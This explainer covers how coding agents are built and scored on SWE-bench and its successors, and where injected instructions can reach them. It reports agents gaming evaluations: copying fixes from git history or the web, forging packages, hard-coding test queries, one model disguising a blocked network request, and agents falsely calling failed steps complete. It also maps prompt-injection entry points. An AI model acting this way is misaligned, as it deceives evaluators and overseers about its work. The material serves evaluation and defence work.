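# Coding agents on SWE-bench: how they are evaluated, how they are built, and where injected instructions can enter

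## How a coding agent fixes an issue, and how outside text can steer it

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read files, run commands and edit code until the model judges the task finished. OpenAI's Codex is one example. Much of the research on these agents uses one benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets the original bug report and the project as it stood before the repair. The benchmark then runs tests the agent has not seen to check whether its change works.

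The same kind of agent also works outside the benchmark, on projects where strangers write the bug reports, documentation and add-on packages. The model may read any of this text. Most of it is helpful, but some may contain instructions that an attacker planted for the agent, and the agent cannot reliably distinguish these from the helpful text.

### From bug report to patch

A repository contains a project's files and their history. Programmers save that history as commits, each a snapshot of the files with an author, a message and an identifying code. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue on the project's tracker. Someone who wants to resolve the issue writes a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, and submits it as a pull request. The maintainers, who have the right to change the project, then merge or reject the pull request. A careful contributor also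 includes tests, which are short programs that run the code and check that it does what it should.

Jimenez and colleagues combined these pieces into benchmark tasks called instances. Each instance consists of the issue text, the repository at the commit just before the repair, the patch that the human developers merged (the gold patch), and the tests that check the result. The SWE-bench dataset stores each of these in its own field, with a warning on the gold patch that anyone solving the problem should not look at it. The agent receives the issue and the old repository and submits a patch. A separate program, the evaluation harness, applies the patch and runs the hidden tests, some of which must go from failing to passing and the others must keep passing.

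A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file on its own. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens, or units of text, it can handle in one call. An issue in SWE-bench averages 195 words and fits easily. The average repository has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, which is more than a context window typically holds, so the model needs a way to find the few lines relevant to the issue.

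The scaffold is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in Codex, which it calls the harness, though this is different from the evaluation harness. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task and a list of tools. The model answers with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request such as running a shell command in a given folder. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. A turn can contain hundreds of these rounds. Everything the model learns about the repository during the run reaches it as text in this prompt.

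### The instance django__django-11451

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Just under half of the 500 instances in SWE-bench Verified, all checked by hand by software engineers, come from Django. The name of this instance gives the repository's owner, the repository and the number of the pull request that solved the issue.

The issue, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* (Augustin, 2019), was filed in June 2019 and reported a small inefficiency in Django's login code. A Django site can have several authentication backends, which are different ways of checking who a visitor is. The standard one, ModelBackend, compares a username and password with the database. When a visitor's credentials were meant for another backend, ModelBackend could receive neither a username nor a password, but it still queried the database for a user with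 no username. No such user can exist, because the username field does not allow empty entries. After finding no user, the code ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow function that turns a password into the scrambled form a site stores.

Django runs the hasher once even when no user matches, so that an attacker cannot work out from the response time which usernames exist. Augustin concluded that skipping the call would not reopen that timing leak, since different backends run different code and take different times anyway. He proposed a two-line shortcut.

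An agent's run on this issue might go as follows. It searches the repository for the name ModelBackend, gets back a handful of file names, opens `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` and reads the function `authenticate`. It may write a short script that calls the function without a username and counts the database queries, to see the fault before touching anything. Then it makes the edit. With the rest of the function put into words, the repaired version looks like this:

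```python
def authenticate(...):
    # 1. no username given? look for it under the site's own field name
    # 2. the fix:
    if username is None or password is None:
        return
    # 3. ask the database for that user
    # 4. no such user? run the password hasher once anyway
```

Finally, the agent runs Django's authentication tests, reads the output and, if nothing has failed, ends with a message about what it changed. Agents vary in the order they do these things, but *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes a recorded run on a neighbouring instance, django__django-11099, that followed much the same steps. In that instance, the pattern Django uses to check usernames wrongly accepted a name with a line break at the end. The agent found the two classes containing the pattern, compared the old and new patterns in a quick test, changed both lines and ran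 the authentication suite, where all 494 tests passed.

Django merged Augustin's change as commit 3ee0834a. The change adds two lines to one file, which is small even for this benchmark. The median gold patch in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two, according to *SWE-Proof* (2026).

The position of the two lines matters as much as their wording. Some sites identify people by email address, and their code may pass the address to `authenticate` under the name `email`. The username is then empty until step 1 fills it in, so a check placed above step 1 would turn those users away. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a version of the patch that GPT-5.2 wrote from memory when a tester asked for it, and that version makes this mistake. OpenAI describes it as the exact gold patch, but its steps are in a different order from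 the gold patch's.

Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a later copy of Django's test file, has tests that would catch this and other mistakes. One logs in with an email address and a password. Another checks that the hasher runs exactly once for a real user and exactly once for an invented one, so an agent that deleted the hasher call in step 4 to save time would fail it. A third calls `authenticate` with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password, and checks that none of these calls queries the database or runs the hasher. This third test is very probably the one that had to go from failing to passing, since it checks what the gold patch changed. An agent that took the issue's title literally and checked only for a missing username would also fail it, because a username without a password would still trigger a query.

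### Why a model can take orders from a file

In the database query that Augustin pasted into his issue, `sql` holds the command and `params` holds the values that go into it. Here `params` is empty. Keeping the two separate is a safety measure. If a stranger types something that looks like a database command into a login form, it goes into `params`, and the database treats it as a username instead of running it.

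Codex builds its prompt from the system message, the tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, project guidance and the user's request, then adds the tool calls and their output each round. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no structural boundary separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

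The model's input does have labels, but no separate program checks that the model gives each passage its proper weight. Every message in the initial prompt that Bolin describes has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of weight), and tool output has its own type. How much the labels influence the model depends on its training. The labels are also coarse. Codex gathers "user instructions" from several sources into a message with the role of user, the same role as the person's own request. One of those sources is AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for agents working on the project, which InfoQ (2026) lists among the inputs. So a file that came with the repository can have the same rank as the user's own request.

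In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads while doing its task. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for injections that lead an agent into unintended, harmful actions. It attributes the problem to agents generally combining developers' instructions and outside data into one input. A later CAISI post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, lists code repositories, emails and websites among the sources of such data.

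Suppose a stranger had added a request to the Django issue that had nothing to do with logins. The model might well ignore it. If the model followed the request, it would issue a tool call that looked like any other to the scaffold. The calls Bolin prints contain the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, but don't record which passage in the prompt led to them. The command would then run with the developer's permissions unless something outside the model blocked it.

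Some instructions in an issue are useful, so an agent that never followed them would be worse at its job. Augustin's issue, for example, gives the two lines to add. To tell a suggestion like his from an attack, the agent has to judge whether it serves the task the user set. That judgement depends on what the text means, and an attacker tries to distort it.

Text can also steer an agent without anyone being malicious. In one example from *XYEval* (2026), the request to fix the username pattern blamed the login form for not cleaning its input, a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash later described that diagnosis as its own first idea.

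### What the agent reads, and who can write it

On the benchmark, the agent starts with only the original issue text and the repository as it was before the fix. An agent working on a live issue can draw on much more.

| What the agent reads | When it reads it | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold's instructions and the user's request | At the start | The agent's vendor; the user |
| Issue text and comments | At the start, or when the agent opens the tracker | On a public tracker, anyone with an account |
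| Source files, tests, documentation, file names | During the search | Anyone whose change the maintainers merged; in an unfamiliar repository, whoever owns it |
| Instruction files, imported rule files and skills | Usually at the start, before the request; skills also when the task calls for them | The project's contributors; the strangers who published the imported files |
| Dependencies (packages the project relies on) | When the agent installs them, opens their files or runs their code | The packages' maintainers, and anyone who gains control of their accounts |
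| Command output | After each tool call | The authors of the program, and of any text that the program prints |
| Web pages | When the agent searches or follows a link | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there |
| External tools, such as servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Tool descriptions at the start, results after each call | The server's operator, and the authors of the messages or records it returns |
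| Sub-agents' reports (from model sessions that do part of the work) | When a sub-agent finishes | The sub-agent's model, under the influence of whatever it has read |

The rows differ a lot in how hard it is for an attacker to insert text. A hostile sentence would have to get past a maintainer to enter Django's source code, but an attacker could simply post one in an issue, without giving a real name. For example, a user called heindrickdumdum0217 filed *Security concerrn in ModelBackend*, an ordinary report about the same `authenticate` function, years after the repair. Developers also import shared skills, which are packaged instructions that improve an agent at some kind of work. Publishing one is hardly more difficult than posting an issue. According to Liu and colleagues, it takes a markdown file and a week-old GitHub account, and nobody reviews the skill for security.

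Command output and sub-agents' reports pose another problem because they relay text from the other rows. If the agent prints a file, the file's contents come back as the output of a command the agent chose to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reproduces a case in which the model made a faulty edit to Django's login forms and received a single block of text containing the scaffold's warning, a list of errors and dozens of lines from the file. A sub-agent's report can even restate, in the model's own words, what a stranger wrote.

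### Attack success rate

Such attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In the tests CAISI describes, the agent works on a legitimate user task and encounters an instruction to carry out a second task, called the injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

Successful attacks vary widely in their consequences. Sending a harmless email to a stranger and downloading and running a malicious script each count as one success, so CAISI recommends looking at the success rate for each injection task as well as the average.

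An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same input and the attacker may be able to keep trying. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per attempt, 25 attempts give about a 72% chance of at least one success. The formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts for a mixed set of attacks, because some injections fail every time while others nearly always work. Even so, a success rate measured from single attempts can badly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

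A low attack success rate also doesn't show that an agent is good at fixing issues, because an agent that never opens the issue will score zero. An agent can carry out the attacker's task and still submit a patch that passes every hidden test.

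## Running and scoring an issue-resolution benchmark

The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from the same pull requests as the gold patches. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from the 12 projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran each candidate's tests with only the pull request's test changes applied, then again with the rest of the pull request added. They dropped any candidate where no test went from failing to passing, or where the project failed to install or run. That left the 2,294 instances, about one in forty of the pull requests collected.

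The two runs also show which tests must go from failing to passing and which must keep passing. The median instance has 51 tests that must keep passing. In 60% of instances, only one test must go from failing to passing, so that test may have to cover everything requested in the issue.

To run an instance, an evaluator builds a container, which is an isolated environment with the project's dependencies and the repository at the commit before the fix. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the evaluator saves the agent's changes as a patch, and the evaluation harness tests that patch on a fresh copy of the repository. Some harnesses have instead run the tests in the container the agent used, which gives the agent an opportunity to cheat.

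The score for the whole benchmark is a fraction:

resolved rate = instances in which every hidden test passes ÷ all instances

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a patch that fails one test out of 52 scores the same as a patch that does not apply. In the first experiments, patches usually failed to apply. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches applied, and about 2% resolved their issue.

### Four sets of instances

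Running all 2,294 instances takes a lot of time and money, so Jimenez and colleagues also published Lite, a sample of 300 that favours self-contained bug fixes. However, nobody had checked Lite's instances for unfair tests or vague issues. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 instances from the full set, with three engineers on each. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that the engineers flagged 38.3% for underspecified issue texts and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. OpenAI kept 500 instances and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

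*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of those 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. The paper's own benchmark excludes fixes of ten lines or fewer, and its average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files. People also added a list of requirements to each issue and, where the tests call new functions or classes, the names those tests expect.

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 instances, of which 731 are public. Deng and colleagues keep another 858 private so that they can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from private code bought from startups. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public instances but only 15.7% of the startup ones. The startups' code may be harder, or models may do better on code they have seen in training, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

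By July 2026 the best score on the public set had reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| Set | Instances | What it contains | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python projects | 3.8% (Claude 3 Opus) | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Lite | 300 | Self-contained bug fixes from the full set | 4.3% (Claude 3 Opus) | Jimenez and colleagues |
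| Verified | 500 | Instances that passed review by engineers | 80.9% (best, February 2026) | OpenAI |
| Pro, public set | 731 | Larger changes in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript | 80.3% (best, July 2026) | OpenAI |

The first two rows show older scores from models that were not run as agents. Jimenez and colleagues gave the models a few files picked by keyword search and asked for a patch in a single response.

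### What has to come with a score

The same model can get quite different results on the same instances, for example in different scaffolds. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models in two scaffolds. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 52.1% in Codex, almost exactly what OpenAI had reported, but 37.4% in a scaffold that offers only a command line. The gap was smaller for the full-size model, which scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in the command-line scaffold. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for it.

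The scaffold may matter less for stronger models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each on a repaired version of Pro. Changing the scaffold moved two models' scores by less than two points and that of the weakest model, Inkling, by 7.5. It had a bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved instance in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

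A score should also be reported with the number of attempts allowed per instance. Most published scores count one attempt, often written pass@1. In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries (pass@4), so comparing one model's pass@4 with another's pass@1 would mislead readers.

Evaluations also differ in the agent's budget, which includes the limit on turns or time and the reasoning effort that a user sets for the model. Deng and colleagues stopped each run after 50 turns, CAIS after 100 minutes, and Dan and colleagues after 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 of 642 runs, but in 65 of those the patch it had at the deadline passed. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus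 4.8 scored 79.5% at its lowest effort setting and 91.2% at its highest on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 instances in nine languages.

When Jain blocked access to the internet and the repository's later history, those two scores fell to 74.4% and 82.0%. About a third of the gain from extra effort disappeared, presumably because the model had used some of that effort to find the published fix. Anyone reporting a score should therefore also state what the agent could reach over the network.

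### OpenAI's audit of Verified

Progress on Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 instances that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these instances.

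In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require a detail of the code that the issue doesn't mention. For example, the issue in pylint-dev__pylint-4551 is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams from Python code, to read type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests fail because the import fails.

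In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue does not describe. The pull request behind sympy__sympy-18199 fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form *x*^*n* = *a* mod *p*. The issue text covers only one of them, a missing root at zero when *p* divides *a*. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only instances that OpenAI selected because a strong model kept failing them, which is where flaws are most likely. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu et al., 2026) wrongly applies it to the tests of Verified in general. OpenAI found flaws in 82 instances, or 16% of the 500. Even so, if nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

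OpenAI also tested for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the benchmark's answers in training. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each instance and had it question three other models over 15 turns, while a judge model checked how much new detail their replies contained. All three could recite parts of the issue text or gold patch for some instances. This test produced the version of the Django login fix that GPT-5.2 wrote from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier django__django-11099, produced the new username pattern and the line numbers of the change.

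*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many points models gain from recalling answers, which their ability to recite those answers doesn't show. It does this by disguising the repositories. A program paraphrases the issue, renames the project's own files, classes and functions (QuerySet, a central Django class, might become LedgerSuite), reorders definitions and rewrites the code around the bug without changing its behavior. Four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised version of Verified than on the original.

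To test whether a disguised repository is just harder to work in, Chen and colleagues also disguised a set of newer instances, created after the models were released. The models needed more steps there too, but they resolved as many issues as they did without the disguise. Familiarity with the repositories is therefore the likelier explanation for the drop on Verified, though the four models were mostly small, and larger models may rely on memory more or less than they do.

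OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to use Pro.

### The audit of Pro and a sum that doesn't work

OpenAI retracted that advice five months later, in July 2026, when it published an audit of Pro's public set. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious instances from the 731. Agents built on Codex then examined each one, with access to the repository and its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken instances, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious instance and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken.

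Models can pass some of the Pro instances that the engineers classed as broken. Excluding those 249 instances leaves 482, which is 65.9% of 731. A score of 80.3% means about 587 resolved instances, so even if the model resolved all 482 sound instances, it must also have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

Weak tests can explain some of these passes. Dan and colleagues describe an instance from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, that asks for a new caching layer. Its tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. OpenAI's engineers named poor test coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 instances. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 passes would remain on instances where the main complaint was that the tests were too strict or the instructions were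 incomplete or misleading.

Some of these could be lucky guesses. A programmer who needs a function that gets an annotation might call it `get_annotation`. But the better an agent picks up a project's habits, the more often it will guess what the project's developers did, so some correct guesses reflect skill.

Prior exposure produces the same result. The tests for the Verified instance django__django-14725 require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, along with 30 other instances that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning text included the possibility that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. Without that text, the solution would have been indistinguishable from a good guess.

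The sources disagree about how badly contamination affects Pro. OpenAI's probes found it rarer and milder than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch from memory. Guan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to write each patch without seeing the issue, and discarded the instance if the patch was correct. This removed 124 instances from Pro and only one from Verified. But experts working with Chen and colleagues found that each model they tested recalled patch or test details for more than 18% of Verified. Guan and colleagues' method therefore misses many contaminated instances, and I would not use its results to rank the two sets by contamination.

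The engineers may also have been too strict. In a separate audit by Dan and colleagues, an automated review flagged 200 SWE-bench Pro instances, and engineers who checked them disagreed with the flag in 45. Finally, the agent may have found the answer during the run.

### Answers within the agent's reach

NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, calls this last possibility solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information that the evaluation's designers did not intend it to have and that would not exist in the real situation. For example, a developer fixing a new bug can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet.

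Agents on SWE-bench have often been able to look up the existing fix. A git repository stores all its commits, and putting the files back to an earlier commit doesn't delete the later ones. CAIS found that the original set-up for SWE-bench Pro reset the files but left the history in place, so an agent could search it for the fix. The merged pull request is usually also on GitHub, and some websites host copies of the benchmark itself.

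Jain had a model read the records of 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web, and in 9% it took the fix from the git history. When both routes were blocked, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes a private benchmark as the alternative, but it also reported the largest drop for its own model.

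Agents could probably have solved most of the issues for which they copied an answer. Jain counts 63% of Opus 4.8's successes as retrieved, roughly 400 instances, yet closing both routes reduced its successes by only about 100. Dan and colleagues found that another frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 instances it solved, and it still solved 237 of those with GitHub blocked. Some of the lost successes may not have depended on copying either, since an agent without internet access also loses documentation that any working programmer would use.

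The 73.0% is still higher than 65.9%, so Opus 4.8 must have passed about 50 of the engineers' broken instances without either shortcut. Looking up the answer explains many of the impossible passes, but the rest must be due to weak tests, guesses, memory or overly strict reviewers.

The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later commits from their container images. CAIS hides the original history, gives the agent a new repository with a single commit, and blocks five GitHub addresses. Dan and colleagues restricted access further, letting the agent's container reach only the server that runs the model. In one run Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to that server, but the request was still blocked. However, old images remain in use, and *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, still reports models taking fixes from the git history on Verified.

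Agents can also interfere with the grading. Pro's original harness ran the hidden tests in the agent's own container and restored the test files, but not the programs that run them. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks by replacing the Python interpreter with a fake, without changing the source code.

Agents have also done something like this without a script. Dan and colleagues caught Gemini, Opus 5 and Inkling forging packages outside their patches when they could not download the ones they needed. With the forged packages, the tests passed in the agent's container, but they failed in a clean one because only the patch carried over. A clean container can't detect a forgery inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues check patches for those separately.

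### Scores after the repairs

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of SWE-bench Pro's public instances and discarded 89. For the other 251, they improved only the harness. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the complaints. When one rewrote an instruction, another who had seen neither the original nor the gold patch had to solve the new version.

Small omissions in the instructions had made some instances nearly impossible. One instance asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. Its hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". None of the systems tested on the old version solved it, but all five systems solved it once the instructions mentioned the ".app" ending.

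The new version, V2, has 642 instances and a Hard subset of 51. These are some of its scores, with the network closed and a clean container for grading:

| Model | Scaffold | V2 | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
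| Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four instances in all. V2 can still show that a small or cheap model is worse than a large one, but it can't rank the best models. The Hard subset spreads their scores out more, partly because Dan and colleagues chose instances that at least two of five model families had failed. Each instance in that subset is worth two points, so small differences mean little.

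Even a score of 99.4% shows only that the patches passed the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 instances of V2 and found incorrect patches that pass the tests for 23 of them. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers to review agents' patches from Verified and concluded that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a patch is secure.

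Developers now differ in what they report. OpenAI has dropped Verified and withdrawn its support for Pro, and the Codex scores in the table come from Dan and colleagues. Others still publish Pro scores but describe how they ran the benchmark. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, names its scaffold and says the developers changed the benchmark's image to keep answers out of the git logs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaks in all four of the agent benchmarks its developers used. They removed the leaked history from the affected images, had a model search their runs for cheating, and reviewed the findings by hand. Scores with such descriptions are much easier to compare than bare percentages, though the developers are still evaluating their own models.

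### Whole jobs and chains of jobs

In all of these sets, the agent starts in a container where the project already runs, and its task ends after one change. SWE-Cycle and Multi-step SWE each remove part of this setup.

Guan and colleagues took 489 instances from Verified, Pro and Multilingual and gave the agent only the issue and a bare repository. The agent has to install the project, fix the issue and write tests for the fix. Nobody can write a fixed grading script for whatever the agent sets up, so a second agent, SWE-Judge, grades the work. It gives one score based on reading the work and another based on running it.

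The best model, GLM-5.1, got full marks on 13.5% of the instances. This can't be compared directly with a resolved rate, because full marks require code and tests that are good as well as working. It is fairer to compare it with results on the same jobs done separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then got full marks on 78% of the installations, 40% of the fixes and 67% of the tests. If success at each were independent, it would get full marks on all three about 21% of the time, but it did so only 12% of the time when doing them together. Guan and colleagues attribute this shortfall partly to agents that keep patching their code until it runs, and partly to trivial tests that confirm whatever the agent has written.

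SWE-Judge agreed with human reviewers in more than 95% of the cases they checked. Where it disagreed with a conventional test script, people agreed with SWE-Judge 98.6% of the time. It relies on the gold patch, and without the patch, the scores it gave from reading the work rose by 18.4 points. It also runs in the same container as the agent it grades, an arrangement Dan and colleagues abandoned because agents could leave forged files behind.

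Zeng and colleagues test whether an agent can build on code shaped by its own earlier decisions. Each of their 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, with two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it version by version to 5.5. Each later step starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one, and the agent solves the task only if it passes every step.

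Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps and solving whole tasks in 18.5% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved whole tasks in 6.9% of its runs, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. If each step succeeded independently at Opus 5.5's 56.8% pass rate, it would complete a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time. It does better because successes cluster. Across all the models, steps succeeded 70.2% of the time after a pass and 14.1% of the time after a failure.

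Grading happens in a separate container. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders before releasing them. In one early version, a background process left by the submitted code could overwrite the file that held the score. In another, a function that stored its earlier outputs appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The released graders change the inputs on every timed call and receive the score through a channel that the agent can't write to.

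The agents' own reports were of little use for grading. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent said the step was complete and mentioned no problems. The graders failed 57% of the steps with such reports, compared with 65% of steps overall.

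## Giving one agent tools to work in a repository

Most coding agents run the same loop, whatever tools they have. In simplified form it looks like this:

```python
prompt = rules + tool_list + instruction_files + issue
while budget_remains:
    if length(prompt) > limit:
        prompt = compact(prompt)       # shorten the history
    reply = model(prompt)
    prompt += reply
    if not reply.tool_call:
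        break                          # closing message
    output = run(reply.tool_call)
    prompt += output
patch = diff(files_at_start, files_now)
```

On the Django login issue, for example, the agent might first search for `ModelBackend`, and the next prompt would include that search and the file names it found. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or the budget runs out, and the agent's changes to the files become the patch.

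Each new tool expands what `run` can do in this loop and what text `prompt += output` can bring in. For instance, a web search tool lets the agent look up how password hashers work, but it also puts web pages written by strangers into the prompt.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the whole prompt every round. If the prompt starts at *p* tokens and each round adds *t*, then *n* rounds send *np* + *tn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With a 10,000-token start and 1,000 more per round, 100 rounds send about 6 million tokens in total, although the last prompt is only 109,000 tokens long. Codex reduces computation by only adding to the end of the prompt. Bolin explains that each prompt then begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse what it already computed. If the user changes the working folder halfway through, Codex appends a message about the change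 and leaves the earlier message unchanged.

This also means that outside text stays in the prompt. An injected instruction that the agent reads in round 3 is still there in round 90, unless the scaffold has shortened the history.

### Purpose-built commands and the bare shell

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had trouble using an ordinary Linux shell to edit a few lines of a file, and the shell gave it no feedback when an edit was invalid. *SWE-agent*, a paper from Princeton, addressed these problems with commands designed for the model and called them an agent-computer interface.

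The search commands return at most 50 matches. If a search finds more, the agent gets only a suggestion to narrow the query. The file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of those lines and displays the result. A linter, which checks code for errors without running it, rejects edits that break the syntax. The scaffold also shrinks all but the last five tool outputs to one line each.

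On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% of the instances with these commands and 11.0% with only a shell when both prompts included a worked example. The difference was 9 points instead of 7 when neither prompt included one. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 points, but it compares SWE-agent with the example to a shell agent without it.

The researchers also changed one part of the interface at a time:

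| Change to SWE-agent | Resolved on Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The search that shows matches one at a time resembles the search in a programmer's editor, but the agent did worse with it than with no search commands. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, since 2.3 points on Lite is only seven instances.

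Models have since become much better at using a shell. mini-SWE-agent, a later program from the same developers, gives the model only Bash. According to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, it runs each command as an independent process, so changing folders in one command doesn't carry over to the next, though edits to files do. In return, moving the commands into a container takes only a small code change, and the saved record of a run is identical to the messages the model received.

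SWE-bench's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to compare models on Verified. They warn that scores from its 1.x and 2.x releases may not be comparable, because 1.x extracts commands from the model's text and 2.x uses tool calls. Epoch AI, another evaluator, saw scores on Verified rise significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

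The highest score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is 97.0%, or 485 of 500 instances, for Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI's audit found flaws in 82 of the instances, so the agent must have passed at least 67 flawed ones. Vals AI ran its agents in isolated cloud sandboxes but does not state whether they could reach the internet or the repository's later commits. The result shows that a shell is enough to get nearly full marks on Verified, though it may overstate how well the model repairs unfamiliar code.

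Vals AI ran two of the models both in mini-SWE-agent and in commercial scaffolds, which include Anthropic's Claude Code and an agent from the company Factory:

| Model | Scaffold | Resolved | Cost per instance | Time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |
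| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |

The bare shell, mini-SWE-agent, scored highest for both models, but it cost two to three times as much as Codex and Claude Code and took about four times as long. The extra work may explain some of its lead, but not all of it, because Factory's agent took nearly as long and scored no better than Codex. With GPT 5.5, almost all of the lead came from instances that would take a person less than an hour. On the 42 instances rated at one to four hours, the three scaffolds scored nearly the same.

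These results are also the opposite of those from the CAIS tests on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5.4 did better in Codex than in a scaffold with only a command line. Vals AI does not describe its settings for the commercial scaffolds, so a difference in reasoning effort could explain the reversal. On this evidence, purpose-built commands no longer reliably help strong models repair code, although a commercial scaffold can make those models much cheaper to run.

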